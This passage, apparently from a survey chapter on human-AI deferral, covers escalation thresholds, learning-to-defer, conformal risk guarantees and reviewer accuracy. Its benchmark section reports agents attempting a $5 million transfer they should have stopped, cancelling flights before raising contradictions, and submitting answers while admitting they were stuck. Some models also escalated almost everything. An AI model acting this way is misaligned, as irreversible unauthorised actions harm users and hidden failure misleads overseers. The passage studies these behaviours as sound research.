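*FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for studying how people and models can share fraud detection, includes a baseline of this kind. The baseline ranks a batch of cases by the model's fraud score and automatically declines the top 5%. It assigns the next cases to randomly chosen reviewers until no reviewer has capacity left, then accepts the rest. Reviewer capacity therefore determines the score below which cases are accepted without review.

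A percentile threshold uses only the order of the scores, so it works even when they are badly calibrated, as long as they rank cases well. But it has no fixed relation to costs. On a day of easy requests, the 15th percentile might be 0.93. Reviewing a request with that score costs $2 and prevents errors worth 40 cents on average, after allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes. On the day after a faulty product ships, the 15th percentile might be 0.70. A review at that score prevents errors worth $5, but the shop releases every request between 0.70 and 0.85 without review, even though all of them are worth reviewing.

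The $5 is roughly what one more review would have been worth that day, so a shop that records this figure can tell when to hire another reviewer. It can't tell from the length of the queue alone, because the queue is 150 requests on both good days and bad days.

Keeping a fixed threshold with limited staff creates a different problem, because cases can arrive faster than people can review them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that a cap on review time limits the reviewers' workload but not the backlog. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per day. If a threshold of 0.85 sends 170 requests a day to people who can complete 150, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 days it reaches 600, and a new request waits four days.

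*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out a compromise in which the threshold falls as the queue grows. It replaces the cost of a review with the marginal cost of escalation, $M$, which is the review cost plus the expected cost of the extra waiting that one more case causes. The system escalates when $p < 1 - M/c_w$. In the paper's experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The reviewer finishes a case in 35% of rounds. The threshold would be 0.75 if waiting had no cost, but the formula puts it at no more than about 0.69 even when the queue is empty, and lower when cases are waiting. The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so a realistic threshold would be lower still.

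Saketos and colleagues also treat the system's accuracy at each confidence level as unknown at the start. The system learns it from reviewers' decisions, but it gets the right answer only for cases it escalates. If the first few reviews happen to make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops escalating cases at that level and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, they use a cautious estimate of accuracy, the lower end of a confidence interval, so the system keeps escalating cases at levels with little evidence.

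The trap matters most when confidence scores are a poor guide to whether answers are right. Saketos and colleagues tested small Qwen models on medical exam questions and used the agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated agreement as a true probability had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, the same policy was competitive with their main method. The random sample used for dual assessment also avoids the trap.

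### Would the person do better on this case?

Every threshold so far uses a single error rate for the reviewer, but people are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer" for this reason. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide them despite its low confidence.

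In the cost rule, this means replacing $e$ with $e(x)$, the probability that the reviewer is wrong about the particular case $x$:

$$p(x) < 1 - e(x) - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

Suppose the shop's reviewers judge 99% of lost-parcel claims correctly, because they can phone the courier, but only 70% of damage claims that rest on a photograph. The threshold is then 0.89 for lost parcels and 0.60 for photographs. If the system scores 0.80 on one request of each kind, the shop should escalate the lost-parcel claim and release the system's answer to the damage claim. Madras and colleagues prove that deferring to a person reduces to an ordinary reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

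The tests used data about reoffending and about patients' health, with simulated decision-makers in place of people. In one test, 30% of the simulated person's decisions about one group were flipped (younger defendants in the reoffending data, men in the health data). The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was still more accurate than either alone. The system had learned to defer more often on the group that the person judged well. When the simulated person was strongly biased against a group, the system adjusted how often it deferred for each group to counteract the bias.

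Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train the answering and the deferring together in one model. They add one output, "defer", to the list of possible answers. Let $q_y$ be the probability the model assigns to the right answer and $q_d$ the probability it assigns to deferring. The training loss for a case is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{person right}]\,\log q_d.$$

The second term applies only to cases that the person got right, so the model learns to put probability on "defer" where people tend to succeed. If the person is right about cases of a given kind with probability $r$, the loss is lowest when $q_d = r/(1+r)$ and each answer gets its true probability divided by $1+r$. For example, if "approve" has a true probability of 0.62 for a request, "refuse" has 0.38, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.32 for "approve", 0.19 for "refuse" and 0.49 for "defer",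 so the system defers. The system defers whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the most probable answer is.

Training both parts together helps most when the model is too simple to handle every case well, because training can then fit the model to the cases it will handle, even if it does worse on those that go to people. In simulations with simple linear models, training the parts together beat training them separately by 6.4 percentage points on average.

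The gain was smaller and the drawback larger in the experiment that used real human labels. Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs, each of which about 50 people had sorted into one of ten categories. For each photograph, they drew one of these labels at random to represent "the person".

| | Accuracy of system and person together | Coverage | Accuracy when the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
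| Trained together | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate confidence scores | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

A person working alone would have been right 95.2% of the time. Training the two parts together raised accuracy by 1.2 points but sent about 28 more photographs in every hundred to a person, or 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. At the shop's prices, those reviews cost $46 and prevent a $20 mistake. The loss that Mozannar and Sontag used in this experiment left out the cost of the person's time, though they note that their analysis can include it.

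Deferring can also increase unfairness, even when the person is fair. In another experiment, on flagging hateful or offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated fair reviewer. When the system used separate confidence scores to decide when to defer, the gap for the two together was 45 points.

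### Several reviewers with limited time

A single best reviewer cannot take every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this for fraud detection at Feedzai, a company that sells such systems. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about it. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, choosing the assignment $A$ that maximises

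$$\sum_i \sum_a P(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\, A_{i,a},$$

where $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and no reviewer gets more cases than they have time for.

Because the solver assigns the cases together, it can achieve more correct decisions than a system that assigns them in order. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana is 95% likely to be right about the first case and 90% about the second, while Ben's chances are 93% and 70%. A system that takes the cases in order gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.65 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.83.

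Earlier methods for several reviewers required every reviewer to have judged every training case, which rarely happens outside research. Alves and colleagues need only one reviewer's decision per case, because they train a single model on the whole team's decisions, with the reviewer's identity as an input. They also train the fraud model separately from the part that assigns cases. They argue that a model trained together with the deferral rule does worst on the cases that would normally go to reviewers, which it would have to decide itself when reviewers are away.

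Their method lowered the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The nine reviewers were simulated, however. The experiment also gave each reviewer and the fraud model roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the result is evidence about who should get a case and has little bearing on how many cases should go to people.

In practice, nobody knows at the start which reviewers are good at which tasks. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods learn this beforehand from stored decisions. It proposes learning it during operation while staying within each reviewer's long-run capacity.

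The next decision-maker can also be another model. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, send a question first to a small language model, then to a large one if the small one lacks confidence, and to a person if the system remains too uncertain. They choose the thresholds to minimise

$$P(\text{released error}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{escalation}).$$

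$\lambda_a$ is the penalty for an escalation when the penalty for an error is 1, so it corresponds to $c_l/c_w$. On general and medical exam questions, the cascade was in most cases more accurate than a single model and cheaper to run. Fanconi and van der Schaar adjust the thresholds as people answer the escalated questions. Their method gets no feedback on the answers it releases, so it is exposed to the trap that Saketos and colleagues describe.

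### Do language models follow the cost rule?

In the systems above, ordinary software compares a score with a threshold. Many newer products instead let the language model choose whether to go ahead or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the recorded human decisions described earlier to test whether their eight models' choices follow the cost rule.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case, such as a loan application, and a statement of how accurate a simple rule is on similar cases. One such statement was that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with credit scores above 700. The model explained its reasoning in one sentence and predicted what the person had decided. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose to act on it or escalate.

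DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation the model's implicit threshold. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, about 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so by the fitted line these models would escalate more than half the time even if the stated accuracy were perfect.

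These tests specified no costs, so no threshold was correct, but the cost rule gives the ratio of costs that each threshold would suit. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much. No ratio of costs would justify a threshold above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A company that switches from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could send far fewer cases to its reviewers, even with the same instructions.

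The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of combinations of model and condition, but this overconfidence did not predict their escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, yet was among the models that escalated most readily.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

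| Correct choices | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change made much difference by itself. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. The figures with more reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250. The scoring may also be too strict in places, because the stated accuracy is an average for one kind of case, and a model may have good reason to depart from it when an application is unusual.

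Fine-tuning appeared to solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly 98–100% of the time, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

But the prompt still contained the accuracy figure. Without it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. The 84% is an average over cost ratios from 2 to 50, and the model did much worse at some of them. When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and almost any made-up figure leads to the right choice. When an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, the made-up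 figures are mostly just above it, and only 48–68% of choices were correct.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule to a known accuracy, not to estimate how likely it is to be right. An organisation with a reliable accuracy figure can make the comparison in one line of code. An organisation without one still has to get a confidence score and check that it is calibrated.

### Do agents notice when they need help?

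An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, can ask for help at any step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the cost rule to agents. A weaker model updates its estimate of the probability that it will succeed as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when handing over has the higher expected value. The best threshold at a given step differs from the one in the simple rule because the weaker model could also continue and hand over later. The method works in simulations but depends on the running estimate being calibrated.

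Two benchmarks from 2026 tested whether agents ask for help when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing information only when asked about one of the gaps.

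The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. The last two columns give the share of gaps the model asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant.

| | All information | Has to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
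| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

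Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Under the cost rule, asking is then worthwhile unless it is nearly as bad as failing, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain these results. The failures came before any threshold came into play, and they differed between models. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

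Training helped Qwen3 32B ask better questions and solve more tasks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded the model for each relevant question, penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had uncovered. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask. The tests were small, with 30 tasks of each kind.

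An agent that always stops to ask would be useless, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models tested on 263 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back.

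Under the cost rule, an agent should need more confidence to take an action it cannot undo, such as sending a payment, than to write a report. But the models correctly held back about as often on tasks that would have changed something (58.5%) as on tasks that asked only for information (61.8%). Three of them tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account when they should have stopped, and failed only because the balance was too low.

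Sometimes the agent asked too late. When told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. More often, the agent didn't act on the warning it received. In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had given the agent the relevant information.

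## Can a threshold guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people?

Some organisations need to limit how often people would disagree with released outputs, for example to at most 10%. They can choose a threshold that guarantees this limit, even with badly calibrated scores, if people have already decided enough similar cases. The guarantee applies to an average over cases and has a stated chance of failing. By contrast, the cost rule depends on well-calibrated scores, and a percentile threshold has no fixed relation to the error rate.

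### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for AI judges, language models that evaluate other models' outputs. The judges in the paper predict which of two texts people would prefer, but the method works equally well for refund requests.

Suppose the online shop has assessors decide 500 past requests without seeing the system's answers. These requests form a calibration set, which the shop uses here to choose a threshold, not to correct the scores. The shop wants to be 90% sure that people would disagree with at most 10% of released outputs. It starts with a strict threshold, counts the disagreements among requests that score at or above it, then lowers the threshold and counts again.

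| Threshold | Requests at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.56% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.76% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.12% | Fails |

The search stops at 0.90, and the shop uses 0.95, which gives it a coverage of 40%. The observed rate at 0.90 is also below 10%, but a sample of 260 can easily look better than the truth. The upper bound allows for this. If $n$ requests clear the threshold and people disagree with the system on $k$ of them, the bound is

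$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, here 0.10. In words, it is the highest true disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still turn up at least 10% of the time. The calculation is exact, and a spreadsheet can do it, because $R^+$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The first threshold needs at least 22 requests above it. With 21, the bound is over 10% even if there are no disagreements at all.

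Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of failure among the tests. If the shop tested ten thresholds, each bound would have to hold with 99% certainty. The bound for 12 disagreements in 200 would then be about 11%, so the 0.95 threshold would fail.

Jung and colleagues avoid this penalty with fixed-sequence testing, in which they set the order of the tests in advance and stop the search at the first failure. The search can end on a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Later thresholds add no risk, because the search reaches them only if that mistake has already happened.

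### Simulated annotators and cheaper judges

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a score that ranks cases badly leaves few cases above the threshold. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues use a method they call simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask it to predict that person's verdict on a new pair of texts. They repeat this for five people and average the probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, the average moves towards 0.5 and the confidence falls.

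For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, compared with using the judge's ordinary answer probability. But Jung and colleagues got most of the same improvement when they put random labels on the examples, with a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, so it is less clear that simulating people helped. On summaries of online posts, random labels again gave most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in ranking.

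Jung and colleagues also save money by trying cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B judges every pair. If its confidence in a verdict is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low. "Escalate" in the paper's title refers to these steps between models. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict, and an operator could send the case to a person.

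Each judge has its own threshold, which the method tests only on calibration cases that the earlier judges left undecided. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if every judge's rate does. The method splits the 10% chance of failure equally among the three judges, so each judge's bound must hold with 96.7% certainty. For 12 disagreements in 200 cases, this raises the upper bound on the disagreement rate from 8.76% to just under 10%.

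Jung and colleagues ran their main test on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases. They repeated it 1,000 times, each time splitting the data at random into calibration and test cases.

| | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, uncalibrated threshold of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen by observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
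| Cascade, threshold chosen by upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The rule in the third row also used the calibration set, but without an upper bound to allow for chance, it missed the target more than half the time. The cascade met the target about as often as the theory guarantees, with only slightly lower coverage.

The guarantee does not depend on which model is used, but coverage does. These judges are old, so the 55.7% coverage is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

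Using five simulated annotators is also expensive. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. Cascades save less when the cheaper and more expensive models make the same mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that typed decision models and language-model judges make mistakes on the same items.

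### Guarantees that promise less

Later methods often achieve higher coverage by promising something weaker. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept a threshold if

$$k \le \alpha n - 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on disagreement. With a limit of 10%, the shop could have up to 25 disagreements in 260 requests. It has 22, so it could use the threshold of 0.90 and release 52% of requests instead of 40%.

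In exchange, the shop gives up its 90% certainty. SCOPE is designed to keep the disagreement rate below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may well give a rate above 10%. Its rule is only slightly stricter than choosing the threshold by the observed disagreement rate, a method that missed the target in more than half of Jung and colleagues' runs.

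Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 judges on pairs of chatbot responses, using 1,000 calibration cases. With the disagreement limit set at 10%, average disagreement was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on the MT-Bench benchmark to 98.3% for a larger judge on RewardBench. Stricter limits reduced coverage. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, it fell from 54.3% to 7.2% when the limit was lowered from 10% to 5%.

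Part of SCOPE's coverage comes from a better confidence score. Language models often favour whichever response they see first, so SCOPE asks the judge about each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives the same response 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its confidence is 0.7. This method needs token probabilities, but it takes only two runs per pair, compared with five for simulated annotators. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the averaged score had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.600 for simulated annotators.

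SCOPE's proof has a gap. It assumes that, at the chosen threshold, a new case will on average turn out like the calibration cases. But SCOPE picks the loosest threshold that passes, which favours thresholds where the calibration cases happened to look good. Conformal risk control, the family of methods SCOPE belongs to, normally deals with this problem by requiring the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes, but SCOPE's loss can go up or down.

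*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly in that situation. The practical danger is probably small here. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that for a fixed list of thresholds, the excess risk grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. SCOPE's measured averages also stayed under the limit.

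Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, set two thresholds at once. The most confident cases go to a cheap model, the middle ones to a slower reasoning model, and the rest to a person. HyPAC limits the error rate over all cases, counting people's answers as correct. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this rate is easier to bound than the error rate among released outputs. It can also make the released outputs seem more accurate than they are. If errors make up 5% of all cases and outputs are released in 40% of cases, then 12.5% of released outputs are wrong.

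On a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC cost 78.5% less than having people label everything, with an average error of 4.0% against a limit of 5%. The saving depends on Zeng and colleagues' assumption that a person's answer costs as much as 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer they allowed. The error rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across runs, so a fair number of runs probably exceeded 5% on their test cases. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test problems. By default, HyPAC uses a bound that is only approximately valid for a finite sample, though the paper also provides exact ones.

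### When confidence is a poor guide to agreement

Searching downwards works best if disagreement rises steadily as the threshold falls. But Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that on extra examples from AlpacaEval, people did not always agree with GPT-4 more often when its confidence was higher, even with simulated annotators.

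The guarantee still holds despite this problem, because fixed-sequence testing needs only an order chosen in advance, although Jin and colleagues present the problem as a threat to the guarantee itself. The problem instead reduces coverage. If the judge's most confident verdicts are unreliable, the search can stop at the first threshold, even when a looser one would have met the limit.

To fix this, they train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities after seeing different subsets of people's example preferences. Training penalises the network when a verdict people agreed with doesn't score at least a set margin above one they disagreed with. This improved the ranking and helped more runs meet their targets. But the judge has to run once for each subset, which is 155 times for five people with five examples each.

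Raising the confidence threshold is more likely to lower agreement with people when the judge must choose among many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared agreement at 20 thresholds. When Qwen2.5-72B chose the best summary, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidate summaries and 34% with 20. A confidence score with no information would give about 50%.

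Li and colleagues therefore split the decision in two. They first find how far down the judge's ranking they must go to include people's favourite. With 99 calibration cases and misses allowed in 10% of cases, they sort the favourites' ranks from best to worst and take the 90th. If that rank is 3, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three candidates. The judge then picks from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up clears a threshold, which they set with the same exact bound and downward search as before. With 20 summaries, the share of comparisons in the wrong order fell to 4% or less at both steps.

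If the shortlist misses people's favourite at most 10% of the time and the second step errs at most 10% of the time, the combined agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This also assumes that the shortlist does not miss more often on the cases where the judge is most confident. Li and colleagues found support for this assumption in their data but did not prove it.

### What exactly is guaranteed?

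The shop's 90% certainty means that if it repeated the calibration many times with fresh sets of 500 requests, at least 90% of the thresholds it chose would keep the true disagreement rate at or below 10%. The threshold it actually has either meets that limit or does not. If the shop recalibrates every month, up to one threshold in ten may be too loose.

The 90% guarantee also applies only to the average across released requests, so a particular request may be less safe. In the calibration set, 60 requests score between 0.90 and 0.95, and people disagree with the system on 10 of them, or 17%. SCOPE's rule would still release such requests, because the easier requests above 0.95 lower the average disagreement rate. The cost rule applies to them separately. If each disagreement is a $20 mistake by the system, releasing one of these requests costs $3.33 on average, more than the $3 it costs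 to have a fallible reviewer decide it. A guaranteed average is therefore useful to an organisation that has promised a certain error rate, but it does not determine which threshold is cheapest.

An acceptable average can also hide poor results for one group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold to keep errors on multiple-choice questions within a limit. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, at least one group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

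Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group and divide the allowed chance of failure among the groups. On school science questions, this eliminated the violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, but it lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, those two models either answered nothing or still exceeded the limit for some group. The version Salem and colleagues ran uses the same calibration cases at several levels of grouping, so its guarantee is only approximate.

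Small groups may have too few calibration requests to certify. If the shop divides its 10% chance of failure among five groups, each bound must hold with 98% certainty. A group then needs at least 38 calibration requests above its threshold if people and the AI agree on all of them, and more if they disagree on any. A shop that receives few requests in Swahili may have to send all of them to people until it has collected enough labels.

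The guarantee also depends on which human answer the organisation chose as its standard. Jung and colleagues use the majority's preference where several people judged a pair. *SCOPE* leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so its guarantee does not apply to ties. Combining several people's answers into one label can also hide disagreement between them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

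### When the model or the cases change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. They also assume that the system stays the same. A new model produces different answers and scores, so the guarantee no longer applies to the old threshold. Finding a new threshold takes little work, because the shop can run the new model on the same 500 requests and compare its answers with those people already gave. If the developer used those requests to tune the new model, the shop needs fresh ones.

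A change in the mix of cases is harder to deal with. Suppose people disagree with 4% of the released answers about lost parcels and 20% of those about damage photographs. If damage photographs make up 10% of released requests and lost parcels the rest, the overall disagreement rate is 5.6%. If a badly packed product raises the share of damage photographs to 40%, the rate rises to 10.4%, although the system is no worse at either kind of request.

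The shop can correct for this by weighting each damage claim in the calibration set four times as heavily as before and each lost-parcel claim two-thirds as heavily. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the conditions for reweighting to work. The right answers for a given kind of case must follow the same pattern as before, and the calibration set must include every kind of case that now arrives. Reweighting would not help the insurer whose system misreads a new invoice template, because the calibration set contains no invoices of that kind.

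The weights must also be accurate. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) notes that the classic result holds when the exact ratio of new to old frequencies is known, but operators usually have to estimate it. *CORA* (2026), which sets thresholds for AI agents that operate phones, weights its calibration cases by how often people now use each app, but does not claim that this restores the original guarantee.

Some changes in the inputs do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from others. It met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried. With an 85% target, however, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% when they had split the chatbot conversations at random. These results are encouraging for an operator whose inputs change only slightly, but the theory does not guarantee them.

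An operator with a steady supply of new human labels can instead keep checking the error rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error rate among released outputs in a moving window of recent cases, and the bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. A later section covers how to sample the cases that people label.

An operator may also need the AI to handle a minimum share of cases, called its coverage, because a system can meet any limit on released errors by sending nearly every case to people. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what it takes to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage after the cases have changed. Its method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or certifies none.

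In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified a threshold 583 times with exact weights and 8 times with estimated weights. All the certified thresholds met their guarantee. To test a realistic change, the researchers then calibrated the system on questions about Wikipedia articles and applied it to questions about news stories. The method did not certify a threshold, and the researchers later estimated that no threshold could have kept errors within the limit while letting the system answer the required share of questions.

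## How well do people decide the cases that reach them?

The right threshold for sending cases to people depends on how often reviewers err on those cases, which are often harder than average for people as well as machines. Reviewers' average accuracy across all cases can therefore greatly overstate what escalation achieves.

Suppose the home insurer tests its reviewers on a random mix of claims and finds that they are right 94% of the time. That average could come from 98% accuracy on the 8,000 claims that score 0.80 or more and 78% on the 2,000 that score less. The insurer escalates only those 2,000, and the system alone would get 600 of them wrong. At 78% accuracy, reviewers leave 440 errors, so the queue prevents 160 errors a month. That is a third of the 480 it would prevent if reviewers were right on 94% of the escalated claims.

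### How far accuracy falls

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured people's accuracy on escalated photographs from wildlife cameras. The cameras, in the Serengeti, take a picture whenever something nearby seems to move, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. An AI model scored each picture for the presence of an animal, and a rule escalated the roughly 1% with scores in a doubtful middle range. Across all kinds of pictures, the volunteers who normally label them were right about 96% of the time and the model about 97%.

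The researchers then recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly, and showed each of them 80 pictures that the rule would escalate. Without any information about the model's output, they were right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it escalated, so the people were hardly more accurate than the model they were replacing.

Difficulty does not explain the whole fall from 96% to 58%. The two figures come from different people, and the volunteers may have had more practice. The researchers also chose the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half, but adjusting for this would add only about a point.

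People and the model also tended to fail on the same pictures. Participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. They were therefore about as accurate as guessing on the pictures where a correction was needed, such as those with a few distant animals on the horizon.

This pattern could make the insurer's reviewers look much better than they are. Suppose each claim has only two possible answers, and the system got 1,400 of the 2,000 escalated claims right and 600 wrong. Suppose also that reviewers are right on 85% of the claims the system got right but only 62% of those it got wrong. They then correct about 370 errors and introduce 210 new ones. The insurer sees them overturn about 580 answers, or 29%, which almost equals the system's true error rate of 30% on those claims. If the insurer counts every overturned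 answer as a correction, it will conclude that its reviewers catch nearly every error.

Sometimes cases are hard because of how the machine chooses them. Face-recognition software searches a large collection of photographs and gives the reviewer those most similar to the target, so the wrong candidates are look-alikes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) reports an experiment in which people who checked such lists were right only about half the time.

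### Should reviewers see the AI's answer?

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw next to each picture. The last two figures in the table follow from averages they report.

| Information shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
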